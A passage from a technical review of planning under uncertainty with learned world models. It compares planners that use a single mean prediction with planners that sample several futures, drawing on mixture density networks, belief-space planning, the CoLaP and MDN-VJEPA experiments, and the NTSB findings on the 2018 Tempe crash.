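- In environment 1, the first step of the crossing always leads to the in-between state $\bar{z} = (1-p)z_c + p z_f$. From there the agent always reaches the goal, after $T$ steps in total.
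- In environment 2, the same action leads to $z_c$ with probability $1-p$, and the agent again arrives after $T$ steps. With probability $p$ it leads to $z_f$, and the agent is stuck for good.

The detour takes $T + \Delta$ steps in both environments, where $\Delta = \lfloor p(L-T)/2 \rfloor$ and the brackets mean rounding down.

The mean next state after choosing the ice is $\bar{z}$ in both, and all other transitions are the same. A mean-only planner therefore starts with identical information and must choose the ice with the same probability $q$ in each. In environment 1 the ice is the better route, so the planner loses $(1-q)\Delta$ steps on average by taking the detour. In environment 2 the crossing takes $T + p(L-T)$ steps on average, which is at least $\Delta$ more than the detour, so the planner loses at least $q\Delta$. Adding the two gives

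$$\text{loss}_1 + \text{loss}_2 \ge (1-q)\Delta + q\Delta = \left\lfloor \frac{p(L-T)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Replanning doesn't help because the first step commits the agent to a route. Extra search doesn't help either, since the planner searches the same information in both environments. In the experiments, about twenty times as much search noticeably improved a single-future planner on only one of four tasks. The theorem also shows that a planner that averages over sampled futures incurs no loss in either environment, but this part assumes a perfect sampler, an exact estimate of the time to the goal and infinitely many samples.

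The size of the guaranteed loss depends heavily on $p$. With $L = 50$ and $T = 10$:

| | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps by the ice, environment 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected steps by the ice, environment 2 | 30 | 11.6 |
| Steps by the detour, both environments | 20 | 10 |
| Guaranteed combined loss | 10 | 0 |

At $p = 0.04$ the formula gives 0.8 before rounding. A detour must have a whole number of steps, so this rounds down to 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The value is small even before rounding because a fall can waste at most the 40 remaining steps, so a 4% chance of one wastes at most 1.6 steps on average. When the possible loss is bounded like this, a planner can ignore a sufficiently rare outcome and lose very little.

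The bridge is different because a fall costs 990 more than a safe crossing, while the detour costs only 5 more. The same argument works with costs in place of steps. Suppose a second bridge always holds but sags slightly, so its end state is always 0.02. A mean-only planner cannot distinguish it from the original. Taking the detour wastes 5 at the sagging bridge, and crossing wastes 14.8 at the original, so the planner's expected loss summed over the two bridges is at least 5 whatever it does. If we also set the detour's extra cost as the theorem does, the guaranteed loss is $pD/2$, where $D$ is the extra cost of a fall, which gives 9.9 for the bridge. This bound shrinks as falls become rarer only if $D$ grows more slowly than $p$ shrinks.

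Chowdhury and colleagues' proof shows that a planner with only the mean can't be cautious only where caution is needed. It can still avoid falling by always taking the detour, but it then does worse in environment 1, where the detour is unnecessary. This result is weaker than their introduction to the theorem, which says that such a planner "cannot avoid an irreversible outcome".

A designer could try to catch the hidden danger by checking whether the predicted state resembles anything in the training data. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the check uses knowledge beyond the mean. It might work when the two outcomes are equally likely, since their average $\bar{z}$ lies far from both. It is much less promising when the danger is rare, because $\bar{z}$ then lies close to the ordinary safe state.

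### Does one prediction ever show the fall?

The theorem assumes that the model has learned the mean exactly. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested what a trained model predicts near a hazard. They used LeWorldModel, which predicts a single compressed representation of the next camera image. They collected moments from unseen episodes of four tasks, choosing those when the agent or the object it was moving was close to a hazard but had not yet fallen. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the representation, then labelled each predicted next state as fallen or not fallen.

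When a fall followed, the model's single prediction scored −1.4 to −1.7 on the probe, where negative means "not fallen". Real images of the fallen state scored 4.2 to 5.6. If we read these scores as log-odds, the probability of "fallen" was about 15 to 20% for the prediction and about 99% for the real images. The prediction's score is roughly what we would expect from the mean of a mostly safe set of outcomes.

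The single prediction did show some of the falls, however. Chowdhury and colleagues report how well its label separated the moments that led to a fall from those that did not, using the AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The label scored between 0.59 and 0.71 across the tasks. Because a single prediction can only be labelled fallen or not fallen, these scores imply that it showed the fall in at least 18% of the real falls on the worst task and at least 42% on the best. An average falls on the fallen side when a fall is likely enough, so the prediction can show probable falls and should mostly miss improbable ones.

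The researchers compared this with 64 draws from a small network trained to reproduce the spread of outcomes around LeWorldModel's prediction. The draws had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94, and the share labelled fallen matched the real frequency of falls well. The researchers also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the original network to vary its predictions. Dropout's AUROC was 0.69 to 0.77. It varies the prediction according to the network's uncertainty, which can be low even when the predicted average is wrong.

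### One broad Gaussian

A model that predicts a spread as well as a mean can still misrepresent the danger. If it fits a single Gaussian to the robot's position at the obstacle, the best fit has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 metre. This puts about 24% of the probability inside the obstacle, where the robot never goes. Sampling from this Gaussian produces false collisions, and a planner that sampled from a single Gaussian took needlessly long routes in Huang's navigation test.

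At the bridge, the same kind of model makes the opposite mistake. A Gaussian with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.14 has the right mean and variance, but it gives a 0.03% chance of a fall instead of 2%. The expected cost under the Gaussian is 10.3, so even a planner that drew unlimited samples from it would take the bridge. The Gaussian underestimates the risk because it spreads the variance smoothly around the centre, when all of the variance comes from a few distant outcomes.

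### Mixtures of futures

Bishop's remedy was to have the network output several Gaussians with a probability for each:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(y;\, \mu_k(x), \sigma_k^2(x)\big).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of branch $k$, $\sigma_k$ is its spread and $\pi_k$ is its probability. Training raises the probability density the mixture gives to the outcomes in the data. With enough components and a large enough network, a mixture density network can in principle approximate any conditional distribution. For the bridge, it needs two narrow components, one at 0 with weight 0.98 and one at 1 with weight 0.02.

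Huang's MDN-VJEPA uses such a mixture in a joint-embedding world model. The total variance of its prediction is the sum of the average variance within the branches and the variance between their centres. A planner can therefore distinguish one broad range of outcomes from two narrow, separate ones, which a single Gaussian can represent identically.

For predictions several steps long, the branches also have to stay consistent over time. Huang tested this on simulated videos in which an object turned up, turned down or went straight on. One version of the model chose a branch separately at every frame. It represented all three branches correctly each time, but 99.6% of its sampled trajectories switched branches at least once. A planner using these trajectories would score futures that can't happen, much as it would with the mean. Choosing one branch for the whole clip stopped the switching.

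Song and colleagues use a list of possible futures, each with a weight but no spread around it. They warn that adding more outputs isn't enough, because the outputs can duplicate one another or leave out rare futures.

Huang's first experiment measured how much better a mixture of two Gaussians predicts outcomes than a single Gaussian when the true distribution is known. Each outcome was a point in two dimensions, drawn from one of two branches with a standard deviation of 0.12 around the branch's centre. The probability of each branch depended on the input, but the models never saw which branch had been drawn. The networks producing the two kinds of prediction were almost exactly the same size. Huang measured the energy distance between each prediction and the true distribution, which is zero only when the two are identical.

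| Distance between branch centres | Single Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 0.0069 | 0.0011 |
| 1.0 | 0.0391 | 0.0010 |
| 2.0 | 0.1379 | 0.0012 |
| 2.5 | 0.1913 | 0.0022 |

When the branches overlap, the single Gaussian is as good as the mixture or slightly better. At the widest separation, its error is 87 times the mixture's. A deterministic model scored 0.8685 at that separation. Making the outcomes noisier also narrowed the gap between the Gaussian and the mixture, because the two branches blurred together. So the mixture's advantage comes from the separation between outcomes, not from its greater flexibility.

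The experiment provides much less evidence about rare dangers, because even in its most lopsided settings the rarer branch occurred about one time in six. In the balanced setting, the mixture's estimate of a branch's probability was off by 0.0115 on average. That error is small for an even split, but it is more than twice the failure probability of 0.005 at which the bridge stops being worth taking.

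Energy distance is also a poor guide to whether a model has kept a rare branch. At the widest separation in Huang's test, a prediction that reproduced one branch perfectly but omitted another with a 2% probability would have an energy distance of about 0.0018 from the truth, slightly better than the mixture's 0.0022. As a branch becomes rarer, the penalty for omitting it falls with the square of its probability, but the expected harm from ignoring it falls only in proportion to its probability.

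## What changes when the planner cannot observe everything that matters?

The bridge either stands or has already failed when the robot arrives, so nothing about the crossing is random. The 2% measures only the robot's uncertainty about the bridge, but the planner still has two possible futures to predict.

For one crossing, the expected cost is the same as if a lottery decided at the last moment whether the bridge held. But under a lottery, a second robot would still face a 2% risk after the first had crossed safely. If the bridge's condition is fixed and crossing does no damage, one safe crossing shows that the next will be safe too.

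### Updating the belief

Suppose the robot has a camera that checks the bridge from the junction where the two routes part. We assume that the camera raises an alarm for 90% of failed bridges and, wrongly, for 5% of intact ones. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 0.269.$$

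An alarm raises the probability of failure from 2% to only 27%, because intact bridges are so common that most alarms are false. Without an alarm, the probability falls to $0.002/0.933 \approx 0.0021$, or about 0.2%.

| Camera | Probability that the bridge has failed | Expected cost of the bridge | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 0.02 | 29.8 | Detour |
| No alarm | 0.0021 | 12.1 | Bridge |
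| Alarm | 0.269 | 276 | Detour |

Evidence can also come from the way things move. Qiu, Zhao and Baker (2019), in *PODDP*, write the update for a hidden fact $z$, a visible state $x_t$, an action $u_t$ and an observation $o_t$ as

$$b_{t+1}(z) \propto p(o_t \mid x_t, z)\; p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, z)\; b_t(z),$$

where $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The first factor is the evidence from the sensors, and the second is the evidence from the motion itself. A car that slows down more than expected has evidence of soft ground even if no sensor measures the ground.

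### Acting on the most likely state

This alarm does not change the decision of a planner that treats the most likely state as certain. The bridge is still 73% likely to be standing, so the planner scores the crossing at 10 and sends the robot over. If the camera's errors are independent, a second alarm would raise the probability of failure to 87%, and the planner would choose the detour only then.

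### Assuming the most likely observations

Another shortcut keeps the whole belief and simplifies only the prediction of how it will change. In belief-space planning, the planner treats the belief as the state to be controlled, so a plan can aim to reduce uncertainty as well as to move the robot. But future beliefs depend on observations that haven't arrived yet. Platt, Tedrake and colleagues (2010), in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, proposed planning as if the most likely observation will always arrive. The belief then evolves deterministically, which let them apply standard planning and control methods. In their test problem, a robot had to locate an object and grasp it at the same time.

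They showed that one version is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise. There, how much a measurement reduces uncertainty doesn't depend on the reading, so a planner that assumes the expected reading still predicts the remaining uncertainty correctly. They also proved that a version with replanning reaches its goal in a finite number of replanning steps, but the proof doesn't cover how much harm surprises do along the way.

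With a hidden fact like the bridge's condition, the reading matters a great deal. The camera stays silent with probability 0.933, so the planner assumes silence and predicts that the probability of failure will drop to 0.0021. It therefore scores "look, then cross" at 12.1 before the camera has taken a picture. A correct forecast would include both possible beliefs, and their average is the present one:

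$$0.933 \times 0.0021 + 0.067 \times 0.269 \approx 0.02.$$

Looking helps only if the robot can turn back after an alarm, and the plan includes no case in which it does. Replanning would correct the mistake here only because the alarm comes at the junction.

Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, identify two limitations of this approach. It relies on replanning whenever events depart from the prediction, and it assumes that a few outcomes dominate and that the robot can reach its goal through those alone. In one of their tasks, a robot has to stack coloured blocks in a given order but can't see the colours at first. If several arrangements are equally likely, there is no good reason to assume one observation over another.

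The shortcut can also understate uncertainty. Qiu and colleagues note that in nonlinear systems it gives only a lower bound on how uncertain future beliefs will be. Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues (2011) point out in *Efficient planning in non-Gaussian belief spaces and its application to robot grasping* that many belief-space planners also represent the belief as a Gaussian, which can cause large errors.

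### A comparison on three driving tasks

Qiu and colleagues compared three planners on simulated driving tasks that each had one hidden fact. Their own method, PODDP, builds a tree of possible futures. At each branching point, it adds a branch for every possible value of the hidden fact, assumes the most likely movement and observation for that value, and updates the belief. It then improves the actions throughout the tree. PODDP also assumes most likely observations, but separately for each value, so the less likely values stay in the plan.

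One competing method acted as if the most likely value were true and replanned at every observation. The other searched for the single action sequence with the lowest expected cost, weighting each value by its probability.

| Task | Hidden fact | PODDP | Most likely state | Probability-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped maze | Whether the goal is on the left or right | 13,331 | 23,840 | 23,879 |
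| Rough ground | Whether the ground on the right is smooth | 22,111 | 22,711 | 22,640 |
| Lane change | Whether the other driver will give way | 121.3 | 130.3 | 152.1 |

Over 1,000 runs, PODDP's mean cost was 44% lower than the most-likely-state planner's in the maze but only about 3% lower on the rough ground, where the vehicle had to make a costly detour to find out whether the ground was smooth.

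The probability-weighted planner accounted for every hidden possibility, as a planner with unlimited rollouts would. Yet its costs did not differ significantly from those of the most-likely-state planner on the first two tasks, and it did worse on the third. This is probably because it looked for one sequence of actions to suit every case. In the maze, the cost rises with the squared distance from the goal, so a fixed plan that hedges between left and right heads toward neither. Accurate expected costs are enough to choose between a bridge and a detour, but here the best action depended on what the vehicle would learn on the way.

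In the lane change, the most-likely-state planner can switch behavior abruptly. The other driver was initially more likely to be aggressive, so the planner braked at once and lost the chance to pass even drivers who would have given way. When Qiu and colleagues raised the initial probability of a considerate driver to 0.51, the planner passed considerate drivers, but its mean cost rose from 130.3 to 143.2. PODDP's cost did not change significantly.

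These results provide little evidence about rare dangers. The example plans for the maze and the rough ground start from beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49, so neither possibility was unlikely enough to overlook easily.

### Drawing the hidden fact once per rollout

A planner that samples futures has to draw the hidden fact from its belief at the start of each rollout and keep it fixed. If it redraws the fact at every step, the trajectory as a whole can be wrong even when each step looks right.

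Suppose another driver is aggressive with probability 0.02, and an aggressive driver behaves aggressively at every step. The two ways of sampling give very different probabilities of harm:

| When harm occurs | Drawn once per rollout (correct) | Redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| After three aggressive steps in a row | 0.02 | $0.02^3 = 0.000008$ |
| After any aggressive step out of ten | 0.02 | $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.183$ |

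Redrawing makes the first danger 2,500 times too rare and the second about nine times too common. In both cases the driver is aggressive in 2% of the samples at any step, so a test of single-step predictions would not reveal the error.

The same mistake can make a planner too cautious at the bridge. If the camera gives no alert, the probability of failure is 0.21%, the expected cost of crossing is 12.1, and the robot should cross. But if the crossing takes ten steps and the planner redraws the bridge's condition at each one, it estimates a 2.1% risk of failure and an expected cost of about 31. It then sends the robot on the detour, which costs more than 12.1.

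The error is easy to make with a learned model because the usual rollout draws each next state from $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t)$, which redraws any hidden fact that the state doesn't contain. Redrawing is correct if the state includes all the relevant history. In one of Huang's simulations, an object's direction, up or down, is redrawn at every step, but its state includes a number that records its recent turns and makes it likely to continue in the same direction. If a hidden fact can change, the planner can draw its initial value and then simulate the changes. Qiu and colleagues instead hold it constant, which they consider reasonable over short planning horizons.

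The planner may also not know which model of the world is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that uses an ensemble of five networks trained on different resamplings of the same data. PETS scores each plan on 20 simulated trajectories, called particles, and the paper describes two ways of assigning networks to them. TS1 draws a network at random for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network throughout, which reflects the paper's assumption that the true dynamics don't change over time.

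Suppose four of the five networks predict that a car will drive straight and the fifth predicts that it will drift a metre to the right at every step. After ten steps, the average drift is 2 metres under both schemes. Under TS∞, one particle in five has drifted 10 metres. Under TS1, a particle has only about a 0.008% chance of drifting at least 8 metres, because it would have to use the fifth network in at least eight of the ten steps. If the road's edge is 8 metres away, the planner has much chance of detecting the danger only under TS∞.

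TS∞ also lets the planner separate two kinds of uncertainty. The spread among particles that share a network comes from chance in the world, and the spread between the networks' averages comes from a lack of data. But Chua and colleagues found that how the particles were simulated made only a minor difference on their benchmark tasks.

### Accurate frames, impossible trajectories

Huang's MDN-VJEPA applies the same principle to the branches of a learned prediction. If $p_{k,h}$ is the distribution for branch $k$ at step $h$, and $\pi$ gives the branch probabilities, the two ways of building a trajectory distribution over $H$ steps are

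$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{k} \pi_{k,h}\, p_{k,h}(Z_h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{h=1}^{H} p_{k,h}(Z_h).$$

Three aggressive steps have probability $0.02^3$ if a branch is drawn separately at every step, and 0.02 if one branch is drawn for the whole trajectory.

Huang compared them in the video experiment in which an object turns up, turns down or goes straight on. The models saw four frames and predicted the next ten, and Huang checked for switches between branches over the last seven, when the branches were well apart. Only 0.4% of trajectories from the separate draws stayed on one branch, about as expected from independent draws. For a typical clip, the simulator's branch probabilities are about 28%, 44% and 28%, so seven independent draws all agree about 0.3% of the time.

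| | Separate draw at each frame | One draw per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Branches represented at each frame | 100% | 100% |
| Average error in branch probability | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Branches with at least one unbroken trajectory in 64 samples | 7.6% | 100% |
| Energy distance from the true trajectories | 0.625 | 0.015 |

The faulty model scores as well as the other, or slightly better, on the first two measures, which evaluate branches without regard to continuity. Over whole trajectories, it is barely better than a single Gaussian, which had an energy distance of 0.670. The single-draw model had slightly fewer parameters, so extra capacity can't explain its improvement. The experiment tested prediction without a planner, and none of its three branches was rare. But a planner using the separate draws would almost never sample a danger that develops only if the object keeps turning the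 same way.

### Lost history in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because they were distracted by a phone. It also faulted the company's management of safety risks, including the system's inability to predict the pedestrian's path.

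According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system generated several possible paths for each object based on its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

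| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
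| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to take over.

A belief update would have kept the earlier positions and used them to shift probability between the classes. A vehicle following its lane is unlikely to move steadily across the road, so each new position would have made that explanation less probable. The system did generate several paths, so the crash is not a clear example of planning on a single trajectory. It shows that considering several futures helps little if the system discards the evidence needed to predict them.

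The system also had no way to give a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from observed movement, but only for an object that it consistently classed as a pedestrian, and it never classed the woman as one. If a model gives a future zero probability, updating by Bayes' rule can't raise that probability, and random sampling can't produce that future.

After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. It ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash and reported the results to investigators. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the newer version classified the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. That version also included other changes, such as allowing for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks,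 so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

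## What have experiments found when planners use one future or several?

An experiment can isolate the effect of sampling only if it keeps the model, the candidate plans and the cost function the same and changes only the futures that the planner scores. Most comparisons instead test a deterministic model against a stochastic one, so a better result may come from better predictions. Two experiments from 2026 come much closer to isolating the effect.

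### One model, two planners

In Huang's navigation test of MDN-VJEPA, a simulated robot has to get past a round obstacle to reach a goal. The course is 1 unit long, and the obstacle, which has a radius of 0.18, sits halfway along it. The robot chooses one number, $u$, between −0.55 and 0.55, which bends its route up or down, and it can't correct the route later. A random disturbance then bends the route by a further 0.24 up or down and adds a little noise. The cost is the length of the path, plus 8 for a collision.

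Huang gave the same trained mixture model to two planners, which chose from the same 41 actions. One scored each action on the mean trajectory and collided in 55.6% of runs. The other averaged each action's cost over 128 sampled trajectories and collided in 0.25%.

The simulator's formulas explain the difference. Suppose the robot starts level with the obstacle's centre:

| Choice | Height of the possible routes at the obstacle | Height of the mean route | Chance of a collision |
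|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 0$ | 0.24 (50%) or −0.24 (50%) | 0, through the centre | Below 0.1% |
| $u = 0.22$ | 0.46 (42%) or −0.02 (58%) | 0.183, just clear | About 58% |

The first choice is right because both possible routes miss the obstacle. The mean-trajectory planner rejects it as a certain collision and looks for the smallest bend that takes the mean clear of the obstacle. It treats that bend as safe, even though the bend sends the more likely route almost through the obstacle's centre.

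The collision rate stayed near 56% when Huang raised the penalty from 2 to 16. Similarly, a mean-trajectory planner at the bridge would make the same choice even if the fall were worse.

Huang also tested planners that used other models, and one that used the true simulator:

| What the planner used | Collisions | Path length | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | 55.6% | 1.197 | 5.65 |
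| Deterministic model | 55.9% | 1.196 | 5.67 |
| Samples from the mixture | 0.25% | 1.163 | 1.18 |
| Samples from a single Gaussian | 0.00% | 1.454 | 1.45 |
| Weighted point branches | 6.0% | 1.162 | 1.64 |
| True simulator | 0.18% | 1.162 | 1.18 |

The first two rows are almost identical, so a probabilistic model brought no benefit here when the planner reduced its prediction to the mean.

The single Gaussian predicted collisions that would not have happened, so its planner swung wide and travelled about 25% farther. Whether the detours are worthwhile depends on the penalty for a collision. If that penalty were a hundred times the penalty for a safe trip, as it is for a fall at the bridge, the Gaussian's long detours and the mixture's rare collisions would incur about the same penalty on average. A mixture planner given the higher penalty might also leave a wider margin.

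The point branches are a simplified version of the weighted list of futures that Song and colleagues proposed. The planner that used these branches accounted for both routes but not for the noise around them, so it sometimes chose a route that barely cleared the obstacle. On recorded driving data, Song and colleagues found that their list scored 12.8% better than a mixture on a standard measure of probabilistic predictions, though they scored the mixture using only the centres of its components. They did not test the predictions with a planner.

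Huang did not test planning on the most likely trajectory, which would probably do better in this layout. That planner would steer one of the two real routes just clear of the obstacle, which would move the other route farther away, so only the noise would cause collisions. The 55.6% is therefore evidence against planning on the mean in particular. The danger behind that figure was also far from rare, because each branch had a probability of roughly 32% to 68%, whichever action the robot chose.

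### Ice, pits and cracked floors

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their planner, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), on nine simulated tasks in which an agent has to reach the situation shown in a goal image. In seven of them, chance can cause an irreversible failure. An agent can fall through ice or a cracked floor, a robot arm can break on a dangerous patch, and a block, a pusher or a cube can drop into a hole. The hazard is visible in every image, and a typical crossing fails half the time.

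For each task, the researchers trained one LeWorldModel, a single-prediction model, and used it unchanged with every planner they compared. Actions came in blocks of five. The planners searched over sequences of five blocks on most tasks, and all except LeWorldModel's published planner carried out two blocks before replanning. Each result covers 200 episodes.

CoLaP generates several futures from this model by adding a small network, the sampler, which shifts each prediction by a random amount. The planner feeds the shifted prediction back into the world model and repeats the process until it has a complete rollout. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the sampler on 5,000 episodes that were not used to train the world model. A world model can memorise the outcomes of its own training episodes, and a sampler trained on those episodes would learn too narrow a spread.

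The sampler's training minimises the energy score,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{z} - z \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{z} - \tilde{z}' \rVert,$$

where $z$ is the real outcome and $\tilde{z}$ and $\tilde{z}'$ are two independent samples. The first term pulls the samples towards the real outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. At the bridge, where the outcomes are 0 and 1, a sampler that draws a fall with probability $q$ has an expected score of $(q - 0.02)^2 + 0.0196$. The score is lowest when $q$ is exactly 0.02, so the sampler learns the true frequency if training succeeds. But a sampler that never draws a fall scores only 0.0004 worse.

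The planner also needs a cost that registers a fall. Under the squared distance that LeWorldModel's own planner uses, an agent that has fallen through the ice close to the goal can score better than one that is safely on a detour. CoLaP replaces this distance with a learned estimate $d(z, z')$ of how many blocks of actions it takes to get from one state to another. The cost of future $k$ is

$$J^{(k)} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \min\big(d(z^{(k)}_{t+1}, g),\, 1\big) + d(z^{(k)}_{H+1}, g),$$

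where $g$ is the goal. The sum counts the time spent before arrival, and the last term estimates the time still needed at the end of the rollout.

The estimated time between two images has to be asymmetric. Falling through the ice takes one block of actions, so a symmetric estimate would also put the way back at one block, and the fallen agent would seem at most one block farther from the goal than before. CoLaP's training, which doesn't need falls to be labelled, pushes up the estimate between random pairs of images but holds it to about one block between consecutive images. A chain of ten recorded transitions therefore limits the estimate from its first image to its last to about ten blocks. No recorded episode leads out of a fall, so no such chain limits the estimate for the way back, which rises towards a ceiling of about 50.

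This method has two weaknesses. It can mistake a temporary setback for a permanent one if the recordings never show a recovery. It also learns the fewest transitions that connect two states in the data, even if some of those transitions depended on luck. If some recorded agents crossed ice safely, the ice looks passable, so a danger beyond the end of the rollout does not affect a plan's score. The optimistic version of FF-Replan also had this second weakness. The tests did little to expose it because the goal images came from only 25 actions later in a recorded episode, about as far ahead as the planner usually simulated.

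### Results on the nine tasks

LeWorldModel's published planner succeeded in 45.4% of episodes on average. With the new time-to-goal cost and a single predicted future, the success rate rose to 53.6%. Sampling futures for a fixed plan raised it to 60.0%, and the full method, which also lets plans branch on later observations, reached 66.8%.

The 60.0% average needs correcting. The paper lists it as the result for eight sampled futures, but on four of the tasks the figures are identical to those its appendix gives for 32 futures. Replacing them with the eight-future results from the paper's ablation (a test that removes parts of the method) raises the average to 63.9%. Sampling would then account for about 10 of the 13 points between the full method and the single-future planner.

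The averages combine very different tasks:

| What can go wrong | One future, hazard removed | One future | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent falls through ice | 100% | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| Agent falls at one of two doors | 100% | 57.5% | 83.5% |
| Arm breaks on a narrow patch | 100% | 67.5% | 92.0% |
| Arm breaks on a wider patch | 99.5% | 69.0% | 90.5% |
| Pusher falls into a pit | 50.5% | 36.0% | 50.5% |
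| Pushed block falls into a pit | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| Carried cube slips into a hole | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| One of two doors is locked | – | 60.5% | 71.0% |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | – | 100% | 100% |

On the first four tasks, the single-future planner almost never fails without the hazard, so the hazard causes the failures that occur when it is present. The full method prevents most of these failures. In the last task, random pushes knock the agent off course, but it can always recover. Planning on a single prediction and replanning succeeds every time on this task, as one would expect from Little and Thiebaux's conditions.

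Better scoring can't fix some of the failures in the three manipulation tasks. The cube barely affects LeWorldModel's representation because the arm fills most of the image, so the planner drops the cube and copies the arm's pose from the goal image. In the task with the pushed block, the safe route first takes the pusher away from its position in the goal image, and the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to complete that route. The published planner pushed the block straight across the pit and succeeded in 37.5% of episodes, compared with 13.5% for the full method. The new cost with one future succeeded in only 14.5%, so sampling wasn't responsible for the drop. Policies that learned to act directly from the recordings, without planning, did best on all three tasks.

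These gains would matter less in settings where plans run into such hazards less often. Chowdhury and colleagues chose starts and goals for the hazard tasks so that the straight route crossed the danger. On the first four tasks, the full method beat planning on one future by an average of 23.5 points. If only one trip in ten crossed a hazard and both planners always completed the others, that advantage would shrink to about 2.4 points.

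The success rate is also a poor measure of rare disasters, because a fall counts as one failed episode, the same as running out of time. A 2% chance of falling could lower the success rate by at most 2 points, even though at the bridge that same chance accounts for two thirds of the expected cost.

### Sampling without a suitable cost

The first four tasks also served for the ablation. Without branching, the average success rates were:

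| Cost | One predicted future | Eight sampled futures |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Learned time to the goal | 67.9% | 88.9% |

Sampling raises success by 21 points with the time-to-goal cost but by only 6.5 with the distance cost. On the task with the wider patch, sampling with the distance cost lowers success from 56.0% to 44.5%. A symmetric time-to-goal cost does no better than the distance cost, at 61.1% with eight futures. Removing the sampler from the full method lowers average success from 91.4% to 70.1%, and removing the time-to-goal cost lowers it to 63.4%. Branching adds only a few points on these tasks.

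The bridge example shows that the benefit of sampling depends on the cost function. If a fall had a cost of 12 instead of 1,000, a planner with unlimited rollouts would calculate the bridge's expected cost as $0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 12 = 10.04$ and send the robot across. It would simulate the falls correctly but treat them as only slightly worse than a safe crossing.

The kind of randomness also matters. With the time-to-goal cost, eight futures generated by dropout raised average success on the four tasks from 67.9% to 75.1%, compared with 88.9% for the trained sampler. Some of dropout's success also depended on the search being able to propose actions outside the permitted range. When the researchers limited the search to permitted actions, average success fell to 67.4% with dropout and 63.2% with the single-future planner, but the full method still reached 89.6%.

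### More search on the same prediction

CoLaP simulates many more trajectories than a single-future planner, so its advantage might come from the extra computation. To check, Chowdhury and colleagues gave the single-future planner 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans, to match CoLaP's planning time. Its average success rate on four tasks rose from 59.6% to 61.8%, compared with 81.4% for CoLaP. Nearly all of the improvement came from the ice task, where success rose by 10 points. At the two doors, the larger search only slightly reduced how often the agent fell, from 42.5% of episodes to 41.0%.

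This is good evidence that the search was not the bottleneck, and it is consistent with the mean-trap theorem. The test equalised planning time but not data, because the sampler had 5,000 episodes of its own. More data for the world model should not remove the trap, but the experiment did not test this. The full method also averaged 63.3% on the nine tasks with a different world model, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on LeWorldModel, though the researchers report no single-future result for the second model.

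### Earlier tests and ordinary benchmarks

Long before these experiments, researchers had studied planning when the future could split into very different outcomes. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) used a 1994 benchmark called Wet-Chicken. A boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but going over the edge sends it back to the start. So when the boat is near the edge, its next position can be either close to the waterfall or far upstream.

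In one experiment, researchers used a neural network that takes a random number as an extra input, so the same position and action can lead to different outcomes. They used it to train a policy, a rule that chooses an action for every state, by averaging the policy's cost over random rollouts. The policy earned an average reward of −2.37 (higher is better), compared with −2.71 for one based on an ordinary neural network and −3.05 for one based on a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that assumed simpler noise.

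In a third comparison, Depeweg and colleagues kept the network's design and changed only the training method. With variational Bayes, a common method that tends to settle on one of several possible explanations of the data, the reward was −2.67. So a network that can represent split futures may still fail to learn them well enough for planning. But the study compared different models and didn't test whether the same model would plan worse with a single rollout.

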